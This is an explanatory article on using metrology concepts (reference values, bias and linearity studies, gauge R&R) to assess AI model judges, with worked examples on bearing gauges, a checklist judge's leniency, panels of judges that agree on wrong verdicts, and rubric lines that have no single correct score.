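# Reference standards and ground truth for evaluations graded by AI models

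## What a reference standard is, and what model grading is

A reference standard is something of known value against which people check a measuring instrument. A cook can check a kitchen scale, for example, by weighing a 500 g calibration weight. If the display shows 504 g, the scale reads 4 g too high. The cook can be confident of this because a laboratory established the mass of the weight beforehand, without using that scale. Developers of AI systems now use language models as measuring instruments too. They give a model an essay and a list of criteria, and the model returns a mark, say 7 out of 10. To find out whether 7 is too high, they would need a correct mark established without using that model, and it is far from obvious where that mark would come from.

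Metrology, the science of measurement, has an agreed vocabulary for such checks, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. Laboratories have used the third edition (VIM3) since 2008, and its corrected version is JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012). A draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), went to a vote in April 2026. Barwick (2023) notes in *Terminology in Analytical Measurement* that the vocabulary began as a common language primarily for physical measurements. JCGM assumes that the same basic principles apply in physics, chemistry, laboratory medicine, biology and engineering. It does not list essay marking, and some of the terms fit essay marking badly.

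### Measurand, true value and reference value

The measurand is the quantity that somebody intends to measure, which may differ from what the instrument responds to. In one example from JCGM's entry *2.3 measurand*, an engineer wants the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but measures it in a room at 23 °C. The rod is slightly longer in the warmer room, so the engineer has to apply a correction, for which there is a formula. Essay marking can have the same problem. If a school wants to know how well its pupils argue, but longer essays get higher marks regardless of the argument, then the marks partly measure length, and there is no formula to correct them.

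A true value is a value consistent with the definition of the quantity. Most people assume that there is exactly one. The approach that JCGM's entry *2.11 true quantity value* calls the Error Approach assumes this too, but adds that in practice nobody can know the value. In the newer Uncertainty Approach, a whole set of values is consistent with the definition, because no definition contains every detail. For example, "the mass of this bag of flour" doesn't specify the humidity, and flour absorbs moisture from the air. The resulting spread of values is called the definitional uncertainty, and it is the minimum uncertainty of any measurement of the quantity, however good the instrument. It is too small to matter when a cook weighs flour, but for "the quality of this essay" it may well amount to whole marks.

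Because true values cannot be known, people compare readings with a reference value, which JCGM defines as a value "used as a basis for comparison with values of quantities of the same kind". A reference value can in principle be a true value, which is unknown, but in practice it is one that somebody has measured well or that a group has agreed on. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) has a stricter definition, which requires that people generally accept the reference value as having "a suitably small measurement uncertainty".

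### What can serve as a standard

The general term in VIM3 is "measurement standard". JCGM's entry *5.1 measurement standard* defines it as a realisation of the definition of a quantity, with a stated value and an associated uncertainty, used as a reference. Examples include a 1 kg mass standard with an uncertainty of 3 µg and a buffer solution with a pH of 7.072 and an uncertainty of 0.006. Because the definition requires a stated uncertainty, a piece of metal stamped "500 g" with no further information does not qualify.

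"Reference standard" means different things in metrology and medicine. JCGM's entry *5.6 reference measurement standard* defines the term as a standard that an organisation designates for calibrating its other standards, such as a laboratory's best weight. In medicine, the reference standard is the best available way to establish whether a patient has a condition. For example, researchers who evaluate a new scan for tumours compare its results with biopsies of the same patients. The biopsy is the reference standard even though pathologists sometimes misread one. For AI evaluations, a practical definition is broad enough to cover both uses. A reference standard is an object, procedure or decision that supplies reference values with a stated uncertainty.

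Such standards take different forms. A laboratory can realise a unit, which means building apparatus that produces the unit from its definition, as a caesium clock does for the second. It can also buy a certified reference material, a substance sold with a certificate of its measured properties. JCGM mentions a set of cortisol solutions in human serum, each with a certified value and an uncertainty. A hospital can run them through its analyser and compare the results with the certified values.

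When the reference is a procedure, the value depends on how the measurement is made. The hardness of a piece of steel on the Rockwell C scale, say 43.5, is the number a technician gets by pressing a diamond cone into the metal in the prescribed way. VIM3 treats this value as a number together with a reference to the procedure, because the procedure defines the quantity.

Finally, a conventional value is one that people assign to a quantity by agreement. For example, the acceleration of free fall varies across the Earth, but a convention fixes its standard value at 9.80665 m/s². JCGM allows the uncertainty of a conventional value to be zero. Agreement can also rest on measurements. When several laboratories measure the same material, IUPAC counts the resulting consensus value as conventional, and the kilogram currently depends on a consensus value of this kind.

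### Calibration and traceability

JCGM defines calibration in two steps. The first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the values of standards. The second uses that relation to turn later readings into results. Suppose the kitchen scale shows 204 g for a 200 g weight and 504 g for a 500 g weight. The first step gives the relation "reading equals mass plus 4 g". In the second, the cook weighs a bowl of sugar, reads 354 g and writes down 350 g. This corrects the result without adjusting the scale, which still reads 4 g high.

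All of this relies on the weights, which also had to be calibrated. A measurement result has metrological traceability if it connects to a reference through what JCGM's entry *2.41 metrological traceability* calls "a documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty". For example, suppose a national institute knows the mass of its standard to within 0.01 mg. A commercial laboratory compares its own weights with that standard and knows them to within 1 mg. The laboratory then calibrates the cook's cheaper weight to within 50 mg. The uncertainty grows at every link because each comparison adds its own. If one link has no record or no stated uncertainty, nobody can work out the uncertainty of the final weight.

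JCGM notes that traceability does not ensure that the measurement uncertainty is small enough for the purpose, or that nobody made a mistake.

### Random and systematic error

Measurement error is the measured value minus a reference value. Suppose the cook weighs the 500 g weight five times and reads 503, 504, 504, 504 and 505 g. The errors are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 g. Their average, 4 g, estimates the systematic error, the part that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. JCGM calls this estimate bias. The scatter around the average is random error, and its standard deviation is about 0.7 g.

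Trueness is how close the average of an infinite number of repeated readings is to a reference value. According to JCGM's entry *2.14 measurement trueness*, it relates only to systematic error. Precision is how close repeated readings are to one another, and JCGM's entry *2.15 measurement precision* lists standard deviation as one common way to express it. Repeatability is precision when the same item is measured with the same instrument and procedure within a short time.

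Measuring trueness requires a reference value from outside the instrument, while measuring precision does not. The cook can find out how precise the scale is without a calibration weight, by weighing the same garden stone repeatedly, because JCGM's reference for random error is the average of endlessly repeated readings. Similarly, a model that gives the same essay 7 out of 10 in twenty runs is highly repeatable, but the correct mark may still be 5. Developers can measure a grading model's repeatability in an afternoon, and may be tempted to report the result as if it were evidence of accuracy.

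### Independence and small uncertainty

Comparing an instrument with a reference can reveal the instrument's bias only if the reference is independent of the instrument and clearly less uncertain.

Both follow from the subtraction. Let *m* be the value one would like to know and *b* the systematic error of the instrument, so that its average reading is *m* + *b*. The reference value has an error of its own, *c*, and equals *m* + *c*. The comparison then yields

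(*m* + *b*) − (*m* + *c*) = *b* − *c*.

If *c* is zero, the result is the bias. If the reference value came from the same instrument, *c* equals *b* and the result is zero, however bad the instrument is. A cook who checks the scale with a bag of sugar weighed on that scale last week will find no bias. Partial dependence is harder to spot. Two scales from a factory with a faulty sensor share part of their error, and that part cancels out when they are compared. Medical researchers use the term incorporation bias for cases where the result of a new test forms part of the evidence for the final diagnosis, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. The same problem arises with language models when a related model produced the "correct" marks, or when people settled on them after reading the model's own verdict.

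The second requirement is that the uncertainty in *c* be negligible, even if *c* is independent. If we know only that *c* lies within half a gram of zero, the comparison can determine *b* to within half a gram at best. According to VIM3 (JCGM), the reference for a systematic error should be a true value, a conventional value, or a standard "of negligible measurement uncertainty".

Calibration laboratories often use the 4:1 rule to decide whether a standard is clearly less uncertain than the instrument it checks. The instrument's permitted error should be at least four times the standard's uncertainty, which is usually stated at a confidence level of about 95 per cent. If a kitchen scale's maker promises readings within 2 g, the weight used to check it should have an uncertainty of 0.5 g or less. If the two contributions are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their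 squares, √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06 g, so a 0.5 g uncertainty in the weight widens the total by only 3 per cent. An uncertainty of 2 g would widen it to 2.83 g, or by 41 per cent.

With a weight accurate to 0.5 g, a scale that appears to be 1 g off passes, because its actual error is at most 1.5 g. Only apparent errors between 1.5 and 2.5 g are inconclusive. With a weight accurate to 2 g, a scale that appears to be 1 g off could really be 3 g off, and the cook can pass it with confidence only if it shows exactly 500 g. The 4:1 ratio is only a compromise between cost and certainty, and it is easy to meet with weights. The cook's weight, accurate to 50 mg, achieves 40:1.

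The same ratio would be hard to reach for essay marks. A developer who wants to verify that a model marks to within one point out of ten would need reference marks accurate to within a quarter of a point. If a single experienced teacher is accurate to within about one point, the developer would need to average the marks of sixteen teachers, since averaging *n* independent marks divides their random error by √*n*. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all sixteen share.

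### How a language model grades an answer

In a model-graded evaluation, a language model scores the answers of an AI system. The system under test answers a question, and a program then puts the question, the answer and usually a rubric into a prompt for the grading model. A rubric is the written criteria for the score, and each criterion is a rubric line. A rubric for a history essay might have ten lines worth a point each, among them "names at least two causes of the war" and "considers an objection to its own thesis". The grading model returns "met" or "not met" for each line, and the program adds up the points. In simpler designs, the model reads general instructions and returns a single number.

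The grading model is usually called the judge. The term properly covers the model together with its prompt and settings, because changing any of them can change the scores, much as replacing a scale's sensor makes it a different scale. The parts correspond only partly to those of the kitchen example.

| | Kitchen scale | Essay and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Mass of the object | Quality of the essay, as far as the rubric defines it |
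| Instrument | The scale | Model, prompt and settings |
| Reading | 504 g | 7 out of 10 |
| Reference standard | 500 g weight with a certificate | No obvious counterpart |
| Traceability | Calibrations back to a national standard | None |

A grader's marks out of ten also differ in kind from a measuring instrument's readings. They resemble what JCGM calls an ordinal quantity, such as abdominal pain rated from zero to five. Such values have an order, but the differences between them have no physical meaning. The step from 6 to 7 need not equal the step from 8 to 9, although describing a bias as "half a point" assumes that it does.

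The rubric can't fill the empty cell in the table, even though people speak of marking "to a standard". The English word has two meanings, and the International Association of Geoanalysts (IAG) offers it as the classic example of confusing terminology. French has a separate word for each meaning: a *norme* is a document of requirements, and an *étalon* is a measurement standard. A rubric is a *norme*, because it lists what a good essay must do but assigns no value to any particular essay.

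Some evaluations give the judge a stored correct answer as well as a rubric. If the question is in what year the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War, the developer can store the answer, 1648, and the judge only has to decide whether "it was over by the autumn of 1648" means the same thing. Without a stored answer, as with the essay, the judge has to decide both what a correct answer would be and whether this one is correct. Many rubrics lie in between, with some lines that contain the expected fact ("gives the year as 1648") and others that call for an assessment ("the argument is coherent"). A stored answer is a reference for checking the answers of the system under test. Checking the judge also requires a correct verdict on each individual answer, known as a gold label, which someone has to establish.

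## How a bias and linearity study works, on a gauge and on a model judge

Factories check their gauges with a bias and linearity study. An operator measures a few parts whose sizes a laboratory has already established, and an engineer calculates how far the readings are from those sizes at different points in the gauge's range. Developers can do the same with a model judge if they have a set of answers with gold labels. The procedure is easiest to follow on a gauge, because the reference values are not in dispute.

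### The steps

ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (2022) treats bias and linearity as separate properties of a measuring system. Linearity is the change in bias over the gauge's operating range. A kitchen scale that reads 4 g high at every weight is biased but linear. A scale that reads 4 g high at 200 g and 10 g high at 500 g has a linearity problem, even if its bias grows along a straight line. The term can be confusing, because SPC for Excel's *Gage Linearity Bias Study*, a sample report from a statistics package, uses the words "Linearity is present" when the package has found that the bias is not constant.

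The engineer first chooses parts, usually at least five, ranging from the smallest the gauge will measure in use to the largest. An error that affects only large parts won't show up in a study that uses only medium-sized ones.

Each part then needs a reference value from a better method. In a factory, this value often comes from a layout inspection, in which a specialist measures the part on more precise equipment. The ASTM guide also accepts values from scientific theory, experimental work by a national or international organisation, or joint experiments by a scientific or engineering group. None of these sources depends on the gauge under test.

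Next, an operator who normally uses the gauge measures each part ten times or more, in random order. The repetition averages out random error. The random order makes it harder for the operator to remember and repeat a part's previous reading, and it spreads any drift, such as that caused by the gauge slowly warming up, over all the parts.

The rest is arithmetic. The bias of a single reading *x* on a part with reference value *R* is *b* = *x* − *R*, and the bias at that part is the average of its *n* values of *b*. Because this average would rarely be exactly zero even on a perfect gauge, the engineer divides it by its standard error:

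*t* = average bias ÷ (*s* / √*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the readings of that part. With twelve readings, a *t* beyond about 2.2 in either direction would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if the true bias were zero.

Finally, the engineer fits a straight line through the biases of all the parts:

slope = Σ(*R* − *R̄*)(*b* − *b̄*) ÷ Σ(*R* − *R̄*)²

intercept = *b̄* − slope × *R̄*.

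Here *R̄* and *b̄* are the averages over all readings. A slope near zero means the bias is the same across the range, and if the intercept is also near zero, the gauge has no detectable bias.

### A gauge that is right on average and wrong at both ends

The standard worked example comes from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), whose manual on measurement systems many factories follow. The statistics program Minitab uses a version in its help pages, *Gage Linearity and Bias Study*, in which one operator measures the inner diameter of each of five bearings twelve times. RDocumentation's *gageLin* lists the sixty readings in a few lines of code, so anyone can rerun the calculation. The example takes the reference values as exact and gives no uncertainty for them.

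| Reference value | Average of 12 readings | Bias | Standard error | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.492 | +0.492 | 0.036 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.125 | +0.125 | 0.129 | No |
| 6 | 6.025 | +0.025 | 0.057 | No |
| 8 | 7.708 | −0.292 | 0.029 | Yes |
| 10 | 9.383 | −0.617 | 0.042 | Yes |

The gauge reads small parts about half a unit too high and large parts more than half a unit too low, so the five biases almost cancel. Their average is −0.053, and JMP's *Example of the Bias Report and Linearity Study* (2025) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.115 to 0.009. Because this interval includes zero, an engineer who looked only at the average would conclude that the gauge has no significant bias. The gauge would also have passed a check on the middle part alone.

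The slope shows the problem. The average reference value is 6, so the five parts lie −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 units from it. Each part has the same number of readings, which means that the five average biases give the same line as all sixty readings:

slope = (−4 × 0.492 − 2 × 0.125 + 0 × 0.025 − 2 × 0.292 − 4 × 0.617) ÷ 40 = −0.132

intercept = −0.053 + 0.132 × 6 = 0.737.

The fitted line is therefore bias = 0.737 − 0.132 × reference value, which puts zero bias at a reference value of about 5.6. According to SPC for Excel, the standard error of the slope is 0.011, so the slope is twelve standard errors from zero. For a gauge like this one, whose bias changes with the reference value, Minitab's *What is a gage linearity and bias study?* calls the overall bias "impractical to interpret".

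The intercept needs more care, because it is the bias that the line predicts for a part of size zero, and there may be no such part. SPC for Excel (2021) analyzes a second data set with nearly the same biases, but with reference values from 7 to 15 instead of 2 to 10. The slope is still −0.132, but the intercept is 1.408, even though no part has an average bias larger than 0.61. For a gauge, it is therefore safer to use the bias that the line predicts at each end of the range of reference values. The intercept has a direct meaning for a checklist, because an answer can meet none of the items.

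The individual readings are also worth checking, because an average can hide unusual ones. At reference value 4, ten of the twelve readings lie between 3.8 and 4.2, but the other two are 5.1 and 5.0. Without those two, the bias would be −0.06 instead of +0.125. Something other than ordinary scatter probably affected them.

### Why agreement cannot replace the reference

Measures of agreement are cheaper than reference values, but none of them can reveal a bias. Suppose that somebody adds the same constant *c* to every reading. The average also rises by *c*, so the distance of each reading from the average stays the same:

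(*x* + *c*) − (*x̄* + *c*) = *x* − *x̄*.

Variances, standard deviations and correlations depend only on these distances. If the bearing gauge read 100 units higher, repeated readings of the same part would still have a standard deviation of about 0.24, and every measure of consistency would be as good as before.

A correlation can mislead even when reference values are available. The sixty readings of the bearing gauge correlate with the reference values at 0.995 because larger parts reliably get larger readings. A constant error or a uniform stretching or squeezing of the scale doesn't change the correlation, but these are the errors that a bias and linearity study is designed to detect. Developers who report that a judge "correlates at 0.9 with human marks" have therefore not shown whether its marks are too high.

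Factories also run gauge repeatability and reproducibility (gauge R&R) studies. Several operators measure the same parts several times each, and an analysis of variance splits the variation in the readings into variance between parts, variance between operators (reproducibility) and variance between repeated readings of the same part by the same operator (repeatability). The sum of the last two variances is the gauge R&R. Because the study uses no reference values, it can't detect a bias that all the operators share.

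This is because each reading can be written as *p* + *o* + *e*, where *p* is the true size of the part, *o* is the operator's bias and *e* is random error. If every *p* were one unit higher and every *o* one unit lower, the readings would be identical, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two cases. The study can establish that one operator reads higher than another, but not that either of them is right. Similarly, three teachers who mark the same twenty essays may agree perfectly even if they all give two points too many.

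### A judge with and without gold labels

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports an experiment that calculated the same statistics for a model judge with and without gold labels. The study used 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with its own checklist of ten lines. Zhu constructed the answers so that the correct verdict on every line was known before the judge saw them, instead of collecting answers and asking people to mark them. For each answer, a program picked some of the ten lines at random and included sentences that satisfied them. When it left a line out, 65 per cent of the time it inserted a distractor, which is a sentence on the same sub-topic that doesn't satisfy the line.

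One question is about how a refrigerator moves heat out of its interior. One of the answers meets five of the ten lines and also contains a distractor, which says that evaporation releases heat into the interior, when in fact it absorbs heat from it. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly gave no credit for the distractor. But it marked the line about an expansion valve as met, although the answer never mentions a valve, so it gave 6 points instead of 5.

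The judge returned ten readable verdicts for 180 of the 210 answers. Zhu first calculated a statistic that needs no gold labels, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient or KR-20, which test designers use to measure internal consistency. With *K* lines it is

KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ*p*(1 − *p*) / *s*²),

where *p* is the share of answers marked as meeting a given line and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. If meeting one line says nothing about meeting another, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the variances of the lines, and the coefficient is zero. If answers that meet one line tend to meet the others, the totals spread more widely and the coefficient approaches 1.

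The coefficient came to 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts. Zhu also calculated it on the gold labels, which amounts to replacing the judge with a scorer that never makes a mistake, and got 0.5231. A developer might read 0.5223 as a mediocre mark for the judge, but a perfect scorer does no better because the variances in the formula depend on how the answers were put together, not on the judge. On the gold labels, the variances of the ten lines add up to about 2.47 and the variance of the totals is 4.67, so the coefficient is 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about 0.52.

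In simulations that held the judge's error rate at its measured 4.72 per cent, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the answers differed in quality. The coefficient was 0.457 for a judge that erred on 20 per cent of verdicts on a varied set of answers, and 0.451 for one that erred on 10 per cent on a more uniform set.

The close match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 is partly luck. Independent errors would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge's errors cluster, which makes its verdicts look more consistent. With only 13 questions left in the analysis, the data also can't exclude a real difference of 0.05. An exact match isn't necessary for the argument, though. Errors can raise or lower the coefficient, so it can't be used to tell how many errors the judge made.

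Zhu tested two more statistics that need no gold labels and apply when answers must reach a pass mark. The dependability index compares how far true scores lie from the pass mark with how far observed scores do. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often an answer would get the result it deserves if the ten lines were a random sample from a larger pool of possible lines. Both lie between 0 and 1, and both are easy to mistake for the probability that the judge's decision is correct. The results below use a pass mark of five lines.

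| Statistic | Judge | Error-free scorer |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 (no pass mark) | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Agreement with gold on pass or fail | 0.928 | 1 |

On two of the three statistics that need no gold labels, the flawless scorer does worse than the judge. These statistics can answer some questions, such as whether a pass would still be a pass with different checklist lines, but they are misleading when used to rate the judge. Zhu cites *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Junhyuk Choi and colleagues, 2026), which took a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, although that figure also depends on how much the scored samples differ.

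Measured against the gold labels, the judge was lenient by 0.46 lines per answer on average. It marked 10.4 per cent of absent elements as present (95 per cent interval 5.5 to 15.5) and only 0.1 per cent of present ones as absent. Across 1,800 verdicts, it wrongly accepted 84 lines and wrongly rejected one. The correlation between the judge's totals and the gold totals was 0.921, which does not show that nearly all the errors went in the same direction.

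These rates are for one judge on one deliberately difficult set. On an earlier, easier version, judges from the same model family made almost no errors. The judge's 30 unreadable outputs, one in seven of the total, should also count against its accuracy. They all came from three questions, two of which had no readable outputs at all. If each unreadable output counts as a wrong decision, agreement with gold at a pass mark of five falls from 0.928 to 0.795.

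For developers without gold labels, Zhu proposes something close to a gauge R&R study, with several paraphrases of the judge's instructions in place of the operators. This is more informative than rerunning the same prompt. In a pilot with 20 answers, two runs of the judge gave identical scores, so the repeatability coefficient was perfect, but a bad judge that repeated its scores would have had the same coefficient. Varying the instructions would at least show how much the scores depend on the wording, although three paraphrases give only a rough estimate. In simulated studies where the true variance due to wording was 0.175, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183. The study also can't detect leniency that is the same under every wording, just as a gauge R&R can't detect a bias that all operators share.

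### How a checklist judge's bias changes with the quality of the answer

Zhu's average of 0.46 lines is a bias, but it doesn't show whether weak and strong answers gain equally. For a checklist, the linearity follows from the judge's two error rates. Let *K* be the number of lines and *T* the true score, the number of lines the answer meets. The false-accept rate *a* is the share of unmet lines that the judge marks as met, and the false-reject rate *r* is the share of met lines that it marks as unmet.

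On average, the judge gives credit for (1 − *r*)*T* of the lines that the answer meets and for *a*(*K* − *T*) of the lines that it doesn't. Subtracting the true score gives the bias:

(1 − *r*)*T* + *a*(*K* − *T*) − *T* = *aK* − (*a* + *r*)*T*.

This is a straight line like the one for the bearing gauge, with intercept *aK* and slope −(*a* + *r*). Putting in ten lines, *a* = 0.104 and *r* = 0.001 gives

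bias = 1.04 − 0.105*T*.

An answer that meets none of the lines gains about one point, one that meets five gains half a point, and a perfect answer gains nothing because it has no unmet line for the judge to wrongly accept. Given the interval around the false-accept rate, the weakest answers could gain anywhere from about half a point to one and a half points.

The slope is zero only if both error rates are zero. So a checklist judge with constant error rates can't be lenient by the same amount at every score, as a kitchen scale can read 4 g high at every weight. If the judge makes any errors, it shrinks the differences between scores. If two AI systems truly average 4 and 8 points, this judge would report 4.62 and 8.20, reducing the gap from 4 points to 3.58.

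A judge with different error rates can show the same pattern as the bearing gauge. If it wrongly accepts 10 per cent of unmet lines and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of met ones, its bias is 1 − 0.2*T*. It scores the worst answers one point too high and the best ones one point too low. Its average bias is zero on a set of answers that meet five lines on average.

The derivation assumes that *a* and *r* are the same for every line and every answer. Zhu's average leniency can't test this assumption, because the two rates are themselves averages over all the answers and reproduce the average bias no matter how the errors are distributed. The scored answers meet 5.51 lines on average, so the predicted bias is 1.04 − 0.105 × 5.51 = 0.46, which necessarily matches the leniency that Zhu measured.

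The errors are distributed unevenly. Three of the 13 questions account for 46 of the 85 errors. Of the 130 checklist lines, 96 have no errors, while the worst five have 25 between them. If those five lines were unmet about as often as the others, the judge accepted them in roughly four out of five cases where they were unmet. The false-accept rate of 10.4 per cent therefore describes hardly any individual line, because it averages many lines that the judge handles well with a few on which it nearly always gives credit.

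Some of this unevenness doesn't affect the straight line. The program chose at random which lines each answer would miss, so weak answers were no more likely to miss the error-prone lines than any others. Averaged over many answers to the same question, the bias should still fall in a straight line as *T* rises, with the question's own average rates in place of *a* and *r*. But the straight lines for different questions are far apart. The three worst questions have about 1.1 errors per answer and the other ten about 0.3. If the answers to all of them are of similar quality, this implies a false-accept rate of about 24 per cent for the first group and 6 per cent for the second. An answer that meets no lines would then gain about 2.4 points on one of the three worst questions and 0.6 on one of the others. The formula therefore predicts averages over the whole set fairly well, but it is a poor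 guide to any single question. It could also fail on real answers, which don't omit points at random.

Errors also cluster within answers, which is more awkward. If errors were independent, the number of errors per answer would have a variance of 0.47. Allowing each line its own error rate raises this to 0.59, but the actual variance is 0.72, so some answers evidently have more errors than their lines can explain. If, for example, the judge more readily credited a missing point when the rest of the answer was good, *a* would rise with *T* and the line would bend. Zhu has released all the verdicts, so anybody can check this by calculating the average bias at each true score. The averages at the ends of the range would be uncertain, because only two of the 210 answers meet no lines and only six meet all ten. An engineer planning a linearity study would have included more of both.

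### Panels of judges that agree on the wrong verdict

Since a single judge can be biased, many developers ask several models and take the majority verdict. Whether this helps depends on how independent the judges' errors are. If 17 judges each err independently on 30 per cent of items, the majority is wrong on about 4 per cent.

Real panels do much worse. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, compared majority verdicts with gold labels on five benchmarks, where each judge chose between two options. They also developed a risk score, which uses no gold labels, to flag the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

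| Benchmark | Source of the gold label | Judges | Majority wrong | Majority wrong in the half with the lowest risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | Human preference between two answers | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | Benchmark's label for invented facts | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | Answer key of a multiple-choice test | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | Expert preference on following instructions | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% |
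| LLMEval² | Preference label from the source data | 5 | 21.0% | 16.0% |

A majority of 17 independent judges with equal error rates would be wrong on 34 per cent of items only if each judge were wrong about 45 per cent of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin. More plausibly, each judge is better than that, but the judges tend to fail on the same items. Some of the 34 per cent may come from problems with the gold labels, because people also disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. That explanation is less convincing for MMLU, which has an answer key. The majority of 17 judges was still wrong on 23 per cent of items there.

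Ba and colleagues call it "correlation collapse" when a panel appears confident because its members share a bias. They suggest overlapping training data, similar training on human preferences and common habits of style as possible causes, though their experiments don't separate these. A unanimous vote from such a panel is weaker evidence than one from the same number of independent judges.

Their risk score starts from a statistical model that borrows from gauge R&R, with items, judges and changes in the judging conditions as sources of variation. For each item, the model estimates the panel's underlying preference. It then produces up to three warning signs. The first is high when the pooled preference is close to 50:50. Another rises when a judge's own confidence doesn't fit the prediction from the other judges, or when the judge is itself unsure. The third is the model's estimate of how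 far the judges' probabilities would shift under different conditions, such as a reversed order of the two answers or a stricter rubric, and is available for only three of the benchmarks. Each sign becomes a percentile *z* between 0 and 1, relative to other items without gold labels, and the risk score combines them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − *z*₁)(1 − *z*₂)(1 − *z*₃)]^(1/3).

A single extreme percentile is enough to raise the risk score. On one Chatbot-Arena item, the judges voted unanimously for an answer that people had ranked second. Two of the percentiles were unremarkable, at 0.65 and 0.48, but the percentile for sensitivity to answer order was at the top of the scale, and the risk score was 0.967. A developer who sent high-risk items to a human reviewer would have caught this one, even though the vote count showed no sign of a problem.

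So the score finds some errors that the votes alone don't reveal. Ba and colleagues also compared only items with identical voting patterns, such as those where the same four judges had outvoted the same fifth. Among these, the risk score rated a wrong verdict riskier than a correct one 69 per cent of the time on average. Chance would give 50 per cent, and the better of two simple measures based on the judges' stated probabilities reached 62. Over all items the gap is smaller, with the risk score at 70 per cent and the best simple measure at 67. In the half of the items that the risk score rated safest, the majority was wrong on 14.7 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent in the half chosen by that simple measure and about 27 per cent over all items.

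The score can't detect an error that all the judges make confidently and that persists when the conditions change. All three warning signs stay low because the pooled preference is clear, each judge fits the prediction from the others, and reversing the order makes no difference. On LLMBar, among items where the panel's average confidence was at least 80 per cent, the score ranked wrong verdicts above correct ones only 54 per cent of the time. Ba and colleagues describe the underlying preference in their model as the panel's consensus, not as a measure of correctness, and caution that a low score doesn't guarantee that a verdict is right.

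The obstacle is the same as in the gauge R&R study. In Ba and colleagues' model, one can shift the estimated preference for every item towards the first answer and adjust each judge's own leaning in the opposite direction without changing the predicted probabilities. The fitting procedure chooses among these equivalent solutions by pulling both quantities towards zero, which is a reasonable convention but adds no information about which answers are correct. The risk score also ranks verdicts without estimating the size or direction of a judge's bias. Ba and colleagues needed the gold labels to find that 23.8 per cent of the verdicts in the lowest-risk half of LLMBar were still wrong.

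## Why a rubric judgment has no reference value of its own

An engineer can study the bearing gauge because a laboratory has already measured the bearings. Zhu could do the same for a judge because the answers were written to meet known checklist lines. In most model-graded evaluations, the developer has a rubric and a pile of ordinary answers, and nothing that says what each answer should score. There is an argument that for many rubric lines no precise correct score exists:

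1. The bias of a judge is the difference between its average score and a reference value.
2. The reference value has to come from a source that is independent of the judge and clearly less uncertain.
3. Only the words of a rubric, as somebody reads them, determine what the rubric measures.
4. Competent readers understand some of those words differently, and more evidence would not make them agree.

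If all of this is true, the uncertainty of a reference value for a rubric score can't be smaller than the spread of defensible readings. That spread is the score's definitional uncertainty. A better instrument can't reduce it, just as a better scale can't reduce the uncertainty in the mass of a bag of flour when that mass depends on the humidity.

### Three lines from one rubric

Suppose someone with back pain asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to take. The chatbot answers that an adult can take one or two 500 mg tablets up to four times in 24 hours, at least four hours apart. It adds that more than eight tablets a day can damage the liver, and that it is sorry to hear about the pain. The rubric has three lines, each worth one point.

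The first line is "states the correct dose". Some readers would require only the single dose and the interval, and others would also require the daily maximum. This answer gives all three, so it earns the point on either reading, and anyone in doubt can check the packet leaflet. The two groups would disagree about an answer that omitted the maximum, but the developer could prevent this by adding "including the daily maximum" to the line. Lines like this are a clear exception to the claim that evidence can't settle disagreements between readers.

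The second line is "explains the risk clearly". One reader gives the point because the answer names the organ and the number of tablets, while another withholds it because the answer doesn't explain what to do after taking too many. Both know the same pharmacology but disagree about how much an explanation has to include. The developer could test how well patients understand the answer. That would first require choosing the patients, the questions and how many correct replies count as "clearly", and other developers could reasonably choose differently.

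The third line, "shows appropriate empathy", is harder still. One reader thinks "sorry to hear about the pain" is enough, while another considers it a stock phrase. A third thinks a short factual question calls for a short factual answer, and would give the point even without the phrase. The developer could replace the line with "contains a sentence that acknowledges the pain", which nearly everybody would score the same way. But the new line is less uncertain because it measures something else, so a cold answer with a stock phrase would pass.

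| Rubric line | Defensible scores for this answer | What could narrow them |
|---|---|---|
| States the correct dose | 1 | The packet leaflet |
| Explains the risk clearly | 0 or 1 | A comprehension test, once somebody has chosen its terms |
| Shows appropriate empathy | 0 or 1 | Little, short of replacing the line |

The defensible totals for this answer therefore run from 1 to 3. If a judge awards 2 points, nobody can show that the score is too high or too low.

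*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes of such disagreement. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what its author meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. The dose line was ambiguous about the daily maximum, which its author could quickly clarify. The empathy line is vague, and its author may have no more precise idea of appropriate empathy than the readers do.

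### Errors that show up without a reference

Developers can detect some errors without any reference value. Suppose a judge compares two answers and prefers whichever comes first, even after the developer swaps them. If one answer is better, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, and if the answers are equally good, both are wrong. A judge that reverses itself on 20 per cent of pairs is therefore wrong in at least 10 per cent of its verdicts, averaged over both orders. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite earlier work in which changing the position of the answers easily changed the judgment.

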